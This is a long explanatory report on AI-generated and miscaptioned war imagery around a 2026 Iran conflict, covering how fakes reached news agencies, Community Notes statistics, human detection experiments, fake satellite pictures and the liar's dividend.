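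Melcher concludes that the system worked, though only after publication, and his comparisons with earlier scandals partly support him. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 pictures by a freelance photographer, Adnan Hajj, who had darkened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. Two years later Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of a missile launch with an extra missile added to hide one that had failed, and the picture reached front pages through the news agency AFP. The *New York Times* exposed the fake within a day.

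The SalamPix fakes went unchallenged for longer. The doubtful picture from Mahabad was apparently available for more than three years before anyone questioned it, and DW examined it only because newer pictures had already discredited the supplier. The agencies corrected themselves quickly once Belga raised the alarm, but there was no guarantee that anyone would do so.

Accidents like this are not rare. Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor at Hochschule Hannover and former head of the suppliers' association, surveyed 534 people in the industry in 2026. He found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier, according to Kaptur. Agencies probably supplied little of it, since AI images made up 0.015% of the catalogue across the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings. However, that figure leaves out AI images the agencies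 hadn't identified, such as SalamPix's.

### Trading up the chain

The idea that a falsehood can climb from small outlets to large ones is older than generative AI. It is usually called "trading up the chain", a name from the 2012 book *Trust Me, I'm Lying* by Ryan Holiday, a former marketing director of the clothing company American Apparel. Holiday describes it as a strategy he developed himself. He places a story with a small blog that has very low standards, a larger blog uses the small one as its source, and a major outlet then uses the larger blog.

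His worked example is a friend who wanted money for a charity's art project:

1. The friend made a video that exaggerated the parts of the charity's work most likely to spread.
2. He put it in a short article for a local blog in Brooklyn, which he chose because the *Huffington Post* often used its stories.
3. The *Huffington Post* duly featured the project.
4. He emailed the links, from a fake address, to a CBS reporter in Los Angeles, who made a television item mostly from clips of his video.

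The charity raised nearly $10,000. At each step, the previous coverage made the video look more credible.

Researchers later adopted the term. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Trading up the chain* treats it as one of the standard strategies by which cases are classified, including a rumour about the drug hydroxychloroquine and a network of copycat news websites. *Source Hacking* (Donovan and Friedberg, 2019) describes related techniques, typically used during breaking news, in which manipulators hide where a claim came from so that journalists and public figures will repeat it.

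The Evin video roughly fits this pattern. It moved from an obscure account to famous newsrooms, but through a minister instead of small outlets. Officials can spread a fake unusually efficiently because whatever they post is news in itself. An editor can truthfully report that Israel's foreign minister has shared a video, and most viewers will take this as confirmation that the video is genuine. The *Tehran Times* played a similar role in spreading the "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" clip, which it took from TikTok.

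The SalamPix pictures spread differently, moving from one database to the next under contracts, so nobody had to make them popular or persuade a journalist that they mattered. Holiday starts with the outlet that has the lowest standards, but these pictures passed through companies that market themselves on their high standards, and the next buyer relied on those standards instead of checking. There is also no evidence that anyone planned the whole route, whereas Holiday's friend planned every step of his.

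Checking how the Evin video first spread on social media might have exposed it, since the trail led back to an anonymous account. The same check would have found nothing suspicious about a SalamPix picture, which may never have been on social media.

Operators can also approach editors directly. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an Iranian operation had used fake journalists to send hoaxes to media around the world, according to The Jerusalem Post. The tactic is similar to Holiday's email from a fake address, but a language model can now write the fake journalist's text fluently in the editor's own language.

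### What counted as proof

Everyone who passed these fakes on had some reason to believe them, and the table lists those reasons. The SalamPix rows are based on what agencies and newsrooms have since said about their procedures. The Evin rows are partly inferred, because the editors' reasoning is not public.

| Who passed the fake on | What they apparently took as proof | What it actually showed |
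|---|---|---|
| Gideon Sa'ar | Israel had just bombed the prison | That the strike was real |
| The BBC, the *New York Times* and ARD | A confirmed strike, a gate that looked right and perhaps the minister's post | That the strike was real and the forger had a picture of the gate |
| Abaca Press | SalamPix was an existing supplier | That nobody had complained about it |
| dpa, ddp, Imago and ANP | The pictures came from Abaca | That a genuine agency had handled them |
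| *Der Spiegel*, RTL Nieuws, DW and others | The name of a trusted agency | Who had sold them the picture |

These reasons are all reasonable, and most are useful in ordinary times, but they concern the event or whoever shared the picture rather than the picture itself.

A real event makes this substitution easier. According to Kaptur, checking a news picture means answering two questions, whether it is real and unmodified, and whether it shows what the caption claims. When the event is invented, an editor can often reject the picture without answering either, by finding that the event didn't happen. Eve Chiu could dismiss the US senator's supposed endorsement because no outcry followed it, but anyone who applied her test to the Evin video would have found an outcry. Israel and Iran's judiciary both confirmed the strike, and smoke was visible over Tehran. According to DW, so many people and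 newsrooms fell for the video because the attack was real.

People who could have exposed the fake also had less reason to, because the strike itself was real. The staff at Evin must have known that the footage was wrong, but it supported Iran's message that Israel had bombed a prison. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, was proudly announcing the strike too. If the strike had been invented, one side would have denied it quickly.

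A sceptical editor would have found little to doubt in the SalamPix captions, because missiles had hit Tehran, Iran has an aircraft carrier, and Khamenei had a son called Mojtaba.

Confirmation that an event happened makes it more likely that genuine pictures of it exist. It raises the likelihood much less for pictures of the exact moment of impact, which require a camera already running and pointing the right way, and an owner able to get the footage out. An editor looking at the Evin clip could have asked how an anonymous opponent of the regime had obtained a recording from a security camera outside a state prison while bombs were still falling. An editor looking at the aircraft carrier could have asked who was flying over an Iranian warship with a camera. The most likely true answer would have been the Iranian armed forces, and that is a reason to check a picture further, even if it turns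 out to be genuine.

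## Has generative AI increased the volume and speed of false imagery?

AI-generated fakes have probably surged in both volume and visibility, but nobody has measured whether the total amount of false imagery has grown. Accounts of the 2026 Iran war usually say that AI changed the scale of the problem, and the Reuters Institute reported a surge in the volume and visibility of AI-generated content. AI's share of the false images that people catch has grown several times over since 2024, and AI fakes tend to reach more people than other false posts. Miscaptioned footage still outnumbers them in the largest dataset.

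### Counting the fakes

Most of the numbers come from Community Notes, because X lets anyone download every note, including those it never shows on posts. Brookings searched the notes for words connected with AI. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) used a language model to read the notes that X had shown on posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted notes about images and videos by the type of fake.

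Two more counts come from fact-checkers. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed Full Fact's published checks. In *What's real anymore?*, Chopra (2026) gave AFP's own tally for the first month of the Iran war.

| Source | Period | Share of what | How it identified AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Around the November 2024 US election | All notes on X | Keywords in the note | 1.5% |
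| Brookings | Early 2026 | All notes on X | Keywords in the note | 7–8% |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | January 2023 to January 2025 | 82,076 posts with a published note | A language model's reading of the note | 7.33% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2026 | 66,135 notes about images | Keywords and a language model | 16.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2026 | 86,131 notes about videos | Keywords and a language model | 12.8% |
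| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | January 2025 to March 2026 | All Full Fact checks | The checkers' own wording | 24% |
| Chopra | March 2026 | More than 500 AFP debunks about the war | AFP's fact-checkers | 20–25% |

Chrysidis and colleagues have the best design for comparing AI with older methods, because they put both in one dataset. They selected notes that mentioned a picture or video and fetched the corresponding posts. They labelled each item with a keyword list and with a language model given the post, the media and the note. Where the two labels disagreed, they ran the model again and used the majority label. Manual checks of 600 items agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

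Miscaptioned media made up 60.2% of the image notes and 75.6% of the video notes. Edited media, such as Photoshopped pictures, made up 23.3% of the image notes and 9.3% of the video notes. The monthly number of notes about edited media stayed fairly level, while the number about AI rose, most steeply for video in the latest months. The dataset has 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025.

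The jumps often came when a company released a popular tool. Notes about AI images rose when OpenAI opened its image generators to free users, and notes about AI videos rose after the releases of Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. Easier tools are a likely cause, but people also post jokes made with a new tool, and notes on those count too. Drolsbach and colleagues found that 18.7% of the AI posts in their data were entertainment, compared with 9.9% of the other misleading posts. None of the datasets built on notes separates crisis imagery from the rest.

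Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI between the start of the bombing and the date of its analysis, the highest level since generative tools became widely available. This figure also does not measure the effect of the war alone. Brookings does not appear to have limited its search to notes about Iran, and the rise had begun about two months earlier, with surges after the Bondi Beach attack and the shootings by immigration agents in Minnesota.

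### How 1.5% and 7.33% can both be right

Drolsbach and colleagues studied a two-year period that included the 2024 election, when the Brookings search found AI in only 1.5% of notes. The two figures do not contradict each other because they are shares of different things.

Brookings used all notes written as its denominator, including many about text-only claims and the roughly nine in ten that X never publishes. Drolsbach and colleagues used only posts on which X had published a note. The choice of denominator can matter a great deal. Chrysidis and colleagues found roughly 22,000 notes about AI-generated images and videos, which is 14% of their notes about visual media but only 1.2% of their initial 1.8 million notes calling a post misleading, although they could not include posts that had since disappeared.

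Published notes also contain more AI cases because raters agree about them more readily. In the same dataset, raters reached a verdict on 36% of posts with AI video, compared with about 30% of posts with other false video, and they found a larger share of the notes on the AI videos helpful.

The methods of identifying AI also differ, because a keyword search finds only notes that contain the expected words. Chrysidis and colleagues, using their own word list, found no reference to AI in about 40% of the notes on AI images and 47% of those on AI videos. The Brookings list is in English and omits Sora, Veo, Grok and "IA", the abbreviation for AI in Spanish, French and Portuguese. Those three languages account for a quarter of Drolsbach and colleagues' posts. A language model can recognise all of the omitted terms.

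The keyword search can also count notes that aren't about AI-generated images. The list includes "bot" and "palm" (the name of an old Google model), so a note about an automated account or Palm Beach could count as a mention of AI. A note that linked to a ChatGPT answer about an old photograph could also count.

As a rough calculation, if the search missed 43% of the notes about AI, and AI notes were 1.25 times as likely as others to be published, then 1.5% of all notes becomes a little over 3% of published ones, which is less than half of the 7.33%. Timing probably accounts for some of the unexplained remainder, since people were writing a great many notes about ordinary political claims around the election.

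Some of the 6,024 posts that the model labelled as AI-generated may be errors. Drolsbach and colleagues showed three people 100 pairs of posts and asked which post in each pair looked more likely to be AI-generated. Their answers mostly matched the model's labels. But the test could miss Photoshopped pictures that the model had wrongly labelled as AI, because a Photoshopped picture still looks more like AI than a written claim about taxes does. If the model mislabelled just 2% of the posts that had nothing to do with AI, that would account for about 1,500 of the 6,024.

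### Is the growth real?

The Brookings figures imply a fivefold rise in a little over a year. Part of that rise could come from changes in who writes notes and what they look for. Since July 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that write notes, as Laprevotte describes, and these programs may target different posts than human volunteers do. People have also become quicker to suspect AI, sometimes wrongly. Brookings warns that a note mentioning AI does not prove that anyone used it.

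Full Fact's output suggests the same trend, though its biases are different. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found 112 checks that confirmed or raised the possibility of AI, which was 24% of everything Full Fact published in those 15 months. The figure would have been 8% a year earlier. The checker stated without qualification that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112, and used "almost certainly" or similar wording in another 13. Those 46 checks alone make up about 10% of Full Fact's output for the period.

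Full Fact does not choose its subjects at random either. Its staff look for claims that have spread widely, could hurt people or would make a good lesson, and draw on posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. Editors who think their readers should learn about AI fakes may pick more of them. Only 20 of the 112 items concerned war or violent unrest, and 15 concerned accidents or disasters.

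Still, it would be an odd coincidence if volunteers on X and professional checkers in London had both become so much more alert to AI at the same time while the amount of AI material stayed the same. Better generators should have made fakes harder to catch, which would have lowered the figures. Google's hidden watermark made some fakes easier to catch, but it appeared in at most 18 of Full Fact's 112 cases, and the Gemini marks in five of those 18 were visible ones. AI imagery has almost certainly increased, though by how much is uncertain.

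### More fakes, or different ones?

AI's share of false imagery can grow without the total growing. Someone who would once have found an old image of an explosion and changed the caption may now generate a new one instead.

AI's share of the false claims that fact-checkers handled does not seem to have jumped between the two Iran wars. After the June 2025 war, the Israel Internet Association found that about a fifth of the false items in its sample were AI-generated. In March 2026, AFP put the proportion at between a fifth and a quarter, though the methods differ and could easily hide a small change. AFP also described its 500 debunks as a rate it had never seen in such a crisis. If both figures are about right, fact-checkers were dealing with more false material of every kind, most of it made without AI. The number of debunks also depends on how many people AFP assigned to the war.

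Old footage continued to circulate. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, reported that much of the false material in Europe about the 2026 war was real footage of other events, and linked this partly to military censorship, which left a shortage of genuine pictures. In October, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) dealt with a six-year-old clip.

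Real footage with a false caption can reach more people than a new fake. In *Videos de un avión derribado y un edificio en llamas*, Martínez Martínez (2026) checked two videos for the Mexican outlet Grupo Animal in September. An AI clip of a US Air Force plane lying in a Tel Aviv street had 19,000 views on X. Real footage of a burning building in Dubai, captioned as an Iranian missile attack on Israel, had more than 766,000.

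Some posts combine old and AI-generated footage. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) describes a video that joined genuine clips from Lebanon and Gaza to fabricated ones. A dataset that gives each post one label has to count such a video as either old or AI-generated.

All these counts, like the fact-checkers' lists of wartime fakes, depend on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose 1,000 false pictures circulate, of which 100 are AI-generated. If people catch half of the AI pictures and a tenth of the others, a researcher will see 50 AI fakes among 140 and conclude that AI accounts for 36% of false pictures, when the true share is 10%. If people are better at catching old footage, the researcher will underestimate AI's share. Nobody knows the catch rates, and they change whenever a new generator or detector comes out.

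The counts also leave out most of the places where fakes spread. X publishes its notes, but nobody publishes an equivalent record for WhatsApp groups, and most of the views in Cyabra's study of pro-Iranian posts were on TikTok. Chrysidis and colleagues had to drop posts that users or X had deleted, and these may include some of the worst fakes. Counting posts gives one that 50 people saw the same weight as one that 10 million saw.

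### Making and posting

An image generator can produce a realistic fake within seconds, according to Chopra. Reposting an old clip is about as quick, but only once somebody has found one that looks roughly like the event people are asking about. If the rumour is that a missile has hit a particular skyscraper, there may be no old footage that fits, whereas a generator can draw that skyscraper on fire.

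Iran fired missiles and drones at Dubai on 28 February, the first day of the 2026 war, but did not hit the Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building. Full Fact found that by the end of that day someone had shared an AI image on Facebook of the tower in flames with debris falling from it. On 1 March, a Facebook user posted a video of the tower falling, spliced together with two other invented scenes. VERA Files (2026), a fact-checking organisation in the Philippines, debunked the video two days later.

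On 2 March an X account named @MojtabaSpoof posted another fake, a video of the tower burning. The caption, written as if by Iran's new leader, read "We fired 1,800 missiles at the Burj Khalifa" and boasted that every one had hit. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*, ran the video through a detector that rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Thai PBS's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* later found a copy in which "We fired" had become "Iran fired", which made the joke read like a news report.

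The Evin Prison video, which appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, is still the fastest case with reliable timing. Miscaptioned footage can appear just as quickly. The *Arma 3* clip of two jets over a city was on X on the first day of the 2026 war. AI has probably not made the first false picture appear much sooner, but it has let people illustrate the particular event in the news, including moments that no camera caught.

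A missile attack on Riyadh's airport on 8 October 2026 destroyed a Saudia airliner, and genuine photographs showed the wreck but not the strike. A fabricated video then showed the missile blowing the aircraft apart, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026), published the day after the attack. When the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked Riyadh again on 18 November, people shared a false video of damage to a skyscraper, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026), published two days after that attack.

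### Do AI fakes spread further?

Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated posts got more attention on average than other misleading posts. A raw average can mislead, since AI posts might do well because they contain more pictures or deal with lighter subjects. The researchers therefore used a regression, a calculation that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In simplified form, it was:

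log(expected views) = baseline + 0.116 × (1 if the post is AI-generated, otherwise 0) + the effects of everything else

The equation accounted for the post's tone, topic, type of media, believability and harmfulness, the account's age, follower count, number of accounts followed and verification status, and the month. Because the equation uses logarithms, the coefficient of 0.116 means multiplying views by e^0.116, or about 1.12, so an AI post got about 12% more views than a similar post without AI. The researchers ran the same calculation for reposts and likes.

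| | AI posts' advantage, raw average | AI posts' advantage, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40.2% | 12.3% |
| Reposts | 16.9% | 15.9% |
| Likes | 47.8% | 19.3% |

More than two-thirds of the apparent advantage in views disappears once the controls are in. The repost figure hardly moves.

Even the smaller figures may overstate how well AI fakes spread in general, because a false post enters the dataset only if someone writes a note and raters approve it. A fake that nobody saw is missing. AI posts in the data came from accounts with fewer followers, 596,041 on average against 881,884, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that they also waited longer for a first note. An AI fake from a small account may therefore have to spread unusually well before it is counted.

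Chrysidis and colleagues measured spread differently. They added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% of images or of videos for that month. Then they divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all posts. A result of 1 means that the category's posts go viral at the same rate as posts overall.

AI-generated images scored 1.56 on average and AI videos 1.25, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos. Edited media scored slightly above 1. Given each category's overall share of posts, these scores imply that roughly a quarter of viral image posts were AI-generated and more than half were miscaptioned. The scores vary a good deal by month because the dataset has only about 2,000 image posts a month, of which about 20 are viral. They also don't control for followers or topic.

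Both studies found that AI posts did particularly well on likes. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, miscaptioned posts drew relatively more reposts and replies, which suggests that people argued over them more. Neither study covers the Iran war of 2026. Drolsbach and colleagues' data end in January 2025, four months before Google released Veo 3, so their result mostly applies to an earlier generation of fakes.

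The data do not support believability as the reason for AI's advantage. Drolsbach and colleagues used the language model to rate how plausible each post would seem to a general audience. Believability was low for 76.8% of the AI posts and 61.5% of the other misleading posts, medium for 16.9% and 32.6%, and high for about 6% of each group. Posts with low believability also got more likes and views than more plausible ones.

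A model produced these ratings after the researchers told it that every post was misleading, which could have lowered all the ratings. People who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with the model's ordering, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the absolute ratings. Many people probably liked the AI pictures as jokes or spectacle, which would explain the pattern. The 6% matters more in a crisis, because convincing fakes were as common among AI posts as among the rest.

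Audience sizes also vary widely. Of Full Fact's 112 items, 22 passed a million views, while some had only a few thousand. The most viewed, an AI picture of a protest in Turkey, passed 11 million.

### How long corrections take

A false post usually waits hours for someone to write a note, and then hours more for raters to approve it.

In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, AI-generated images and videos took longer to receive a first note than miscaptioned ones. The median wait for images was 11.7 hours if AI-generated and 9.4 hours if miscaptioned. For videos, it was 11.3 hours if AI-generated and 9.1 hours if miscaptioned. This may be because AI-generated media has no earlier upload for a note to link to.

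The rating stage adds more delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours to a first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) finds that the longer people took to write a note, the longer raters took to approve it and the less likely they were to approve it at all.

AI posts are a partial exception to this pattern, since raters agree on them more often once a note exists. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws and links to detection tools make agreement easier. If so, the difference should shrink as generators stop making visible mistakes.

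Estimates of the total delay vary with the period and the sample. The research cited by Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours, while *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. It also reports that fewer than one in seven helpful notes are in place by the time a post has had half of its eventual attention.

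A note that does appear modestly reduces a post's reach. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares posts that received notes with a blend of similar posts that did not. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 13.5% fewer new views than they otherwise would have. The reduction in total views, including those from before the note, was 5.5%.

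Those two percentages imply that about 40% of views would have come after the note, twice the 20% left by the 80% figure. The studies used different posts, and the true proportion probably depends heavily on the kind of post. By either estimate, most people saw the post without a correction.

The best-documented example is another fake of the Burj Khalifa, separate from the three described above. An X account posted an AI video of the tower collapsing in a cloud of dust. Twenty hours later, Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, pointed out that it had 10 million views and no note. According to Chopra, X attached a note a few hours later, when the video had more than 12 million views. That is more than any item in Full Fact's dataset.

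The wait for a note was typical of Community Notes, but the audience was unusually large. The video drew 10 million views in 20 hours, an average of half a million an hour. If the "few hours" were about four, the video was still spreading at that rate when the note appeared, and each hour of delay meant roughly another half a million views without a correction.

Most of those viewers would still have seen the video if X had attached a note earlier. If a note added after the first hour, at half a million views, had reduced later views by the average 13.5%, the video would have reached about 10.4 million views instead of 12 million. A note on so new a post might have done better than that average, which includes notes attached to posts of all ages. The larger gain would have been that almost 10 million of those views included a correction.

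## Are the fakes believed, and is genuine footage still believed?

View counts show how many people may have seen a fake, but not how many believed it. In experiments, people do only somewhat better than chance at telling AI-generated video from camera footage, and they reject real videos about as often as they accept generated ones. Fakes can mislead people, and they also give people a reason to disbelieve genuine pictures. During the 2026 Iran war, people dismissed a photograph of children's graves and several videos of a living prime minister as AI-generated.

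### How well people recognise AI

For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues generated 21 short videos of everyday scenes with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each with real footage of the same subject. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched nine generated and nine real videos, without sound and never both versions of a subject. After each video, they said whether they thought it was AI, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends.

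Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61.5% of the AI videos and 63.5% of the real ones, so they had almost no general tendency to trust or distrust what they saw.

When most videos are real, a viewer with those error rates can flag more genuine videos than fakes. If a person with average results watches 1,000 videos, of which 100 are AI-generated, she correctly flags about 62 of the fakes and wrongly flags about 329 of the real videos, so roughly five out of six videos she flags are genuine. Someone who knew that fakes were rare would probably flag fewer videos, but would then miss more of the fakes.

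Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share videos they thought were real, and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. The overall link between overconfidence and sharing was modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation, and it does not show that overconfidence causes sharing.

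Other recent experiments gave very different results. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed silent clips about film, history and the environment to people recruited through university mailing lists and online forums. *FakeParts* (2025) focuses on videos in which AI has changed only part of the picture or a stretch of time. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a public web test. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult cases.

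| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Source of the fakes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Everyday videos | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62.5% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | 87 | 36 video clips | Three AI video techniques | About 60% |
| *FakeParts* | 80 | 20 video clips each | Many tools, including Veo 2 | 75.3% |
| *Human Factors* | 1,664 | 20 portraits each | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85.2% |
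| Pavão | 165 | 20 images each | Midjourney | 54% |

The range from 54% to 85% mostly reflects which pictures the researchers chose and who took the test. Xue and colleagues also removed unrealistic AI videos before showing the rest to participants. None of these percentages measures how well people can spot AI-generated media in general.

Accuracy also varies widely between techniques, which averages don't show. According to Xue and colleagues, participants in *Synthetic Realities* correctly judged only 43% of the clips made from a typed description alone, taking most of them for real. That result rests on six clips, so a couple of unusually good ones could account for it. In *FakeParts*, people noticed an obvious change of visual style more easily than a small area filled in by software, which is the kind of change AI makes when it sharpens a news photograph.

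None of the five experiments tested war footage, where darkness and distance would hide a generator's mistakes and few viewers know what a missile impact looks like. However, the cinematic style of many fakes from the Iran war may have made them easier to recognize. Removing the sound probably affects detection too, since newer generators produce sound, and flaws in a voice or an explosion can help a listener spot a fake.

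Participants in the tests were also told to look for fakes, which people seldom do when scrolling through a feed. Alexios Mantzarlis, a veteran fact-checker, told the Reuters Institute that people scroll past pictures they would recognise as AI-generated if they paused, and are left with a rough impression of what they saw. He thinks AI material misleads most when it appears alongside real material. These are his opinions, and none of the experiments measured these effects.

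### What a real event or a source adds

The participants saw videos without a news caption or an account name, so their scores measure only how real the pictures looked. Drolsbach and colleagues' ratings suggested that most AI posts on X were not very believable in themselves. But a real event can make even a mediocre picture convincing, much as the strike on Evin Prison helped make the fake video of it believable.

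After the strike on the primary school in Minab, social media users shared an AI-generated image of funeral prayers for the girls who died. Dawn's *Viral photo of funeral for girls killed in Israeli strike* (2026) notes that the photo frames beside two of the bodies were identical. Few people who had just read about dozens of dead children would have compared the frames.

Months later, before Iran's first match at the football World Cup, people shared an AI image of an Iranian player holding a pink school bag. According to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*, the image carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools, and neither the kit nor the scene matched any of the team's matches that year. The team really had held up school bags in March in memory of the dead, so anyone who remembered the tribute had a good reason to accept the picture.

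Whether people believe a picture can depend as much on who presents it as on the event it shows. The New Voice of Ukraine reported in December 2026 that a Russian regiment commander had presented AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances that never happened (*Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*). His superiors might have been far more suspicious of the same videos from an unknown account.

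### Why fake satellite pictures persuade

The *Tehran Times* post about a destroyed American radar in Qatar had "before" and "after" overhead pictures, neither of which showed Qatar. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported that the fake was made from a Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) dates the original to 10 February 2025 and identifies the site as the American naval base in Manama.

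Chopra's story, which the Taipei Times also printed, notes that a row of parked cars stood in identical positions in the authentic picture and the manipulated one. If a satellite had taken the second picture after an attack more than a year later, at least some of the cars would have moved. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, reports that the "after" picture also contained Google's hidden watermark and buildings that were missing from the "before" picture.

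Real attacks made the fake harder to dismiss. Two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar that social media users named as the location. Iran had also hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite pictures published by Reuters showed damage to the same white dome that appeared destroyed in the fake. Someone who looked up either base would have found that Iran had attacked it, but the claimed location and the particular damage in the picture were false.

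Most people have almost no experience with satellite pictures. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification in Greece, told DW that hardly anyone would notice a small altered detail in one. An overhead view also lacks most of the features that exposed other fakes, such as hands, faces and shop signs. The "before" picture helps the forger too, because it is genuine and a viewer who checks it will find a match.

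Satellite pictures also look like the work of experts. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told DW that people assume these pictures must be hard to fake because they are complicated to capture, but that one has nothing to do with the other. A forger can take a free picture from Google Earth and tell an AI tool to add a crater. Satellite pictures were faked before generative AI, as when Russia published forgeries about the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, but now an amateur can make them.

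Some forgers also imitate experts. An X account used the stolen logo of MizarVision, a satellite analysis company in Shanghai that publishes only on two Chinese platforms. It posted a black-and-white image of burning oil tanks at Ras Laffan in Qatar, with nearly all the smoke plumes at the same stage. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, told the Reuters Institute that AI satellite pictures let state-aligned actors "cosmetically validate official accounts". Such pictures make an official's claim look independently confirmed without adding any information.

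Real satellite pictures became scarcer just as the fakes appeared. Planet Labs, the largest commercial operator of imaging satellites, delayed its high-resolution pictures of the Middle East by two weeks, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site citing *The Economist*. Satellite companies delayed pictures to keep armies from using them to choose targets, but this also left fact-checkers without a recent picture to compare with a suspicious one.

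Recent genuine pictures can help expose fakes. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, people posted satellite images of the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor's own pictures of the airport showed that the posted images were false.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit people gain from dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named it, wrote in *Deep Fakes* (2019) that deepfake technology helps liars "avoid accountability for things that are in fact true".

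They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because a denial works only if its audience knows such fakes are possible. Warnings can therefore do harm as well as good. Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which an intervention made people better at identifying deepfakes but 9% worse at identifying real media.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) provides the best test of the dividend, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving an American politician from a text report or, in two of the studies, sometimes from a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake. Others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no response. All participants rated their support for the politician.

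The researchers tested two ways of calling the story fake. One stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty.

Both worked against text reports. In one study, according to a Brookings article about the research, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they would not support the politician. That fell to between 32% and 34% after a false claim that the story was misinformation. Even people from the opposing party were susceptible.

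Claims that a real scandal was fake mostly failed when people had seen it on video. In one study, an appeal to loyalty did reduce the damage, but Schiff and colleagues treat that result as an exception.

The effects on belief were mixed, so these results do not show that participants had stopped believing the story. Trust in the media did not generally fall. Calling a story fake worked at least as well as a plain denial, but if the two were close, much of the dividend would come from simply denying the story, which politicians did long before AI. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos.

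The finding that video resists denial is the least certain part of the result today. Schiff and colleagues published in February 2024, more than a year before Google released Veo 3, so their participants had less reason than viewers do now to think that a computer could have made a video. The scandals were also domestic American ones, and a war gives people stronger reasons to reject what they see.

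Twomey and colleagues' study of tweets about the war in Ukraine provides looser evidence, but from a real war. They searched for "deepfake" along with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin", then used thematic analysis, grouping the tweets by recurring ideas. They found many users who called real media deepfakes, and some who believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

The search returned only people who were already talking about deepfakes, so it cannot provide an effect size or show how common such doubts were. It does establish that the idea that a deepfake could hide a leader's death was circulating four years before it reached Israel.

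### The graves at Minab

Days after the Minab strike, which Alimardani and Rigot attribute to the United States, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but it was later verified as authentic.

Mahsa Alimardani, who also works for WITNESS, a human rights group that specialises in video evidence, told the Reuters Institute that doubters had dismissed pictures from Minab by writing that the lighting was too good or that a scene looked like a performance. These are judgements about style, and a professional photograph of a real funeral on a clear day could prompt both objections.

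The doubters had other reasons to be suspicious. The picture came from a government that had lied about civilian deaths for decades, and AI-generated images of the same event were circulating, including those of the funeral prayers and the schoolbag posted by Iran's embassy in Austria. Neither fact was evidence against this photograph, but together they made the accusation easy to believe.

The case only partly fits Chesney and Citron's idea. They describe a liar who denies evidence of his own conduct, but the people who dismissed the evidence of the graves had not bombed the school. These people opposed the Iranian government and did not want it to have a grievance. Any benefit went to the American military, which did not need to make the accusation itself.

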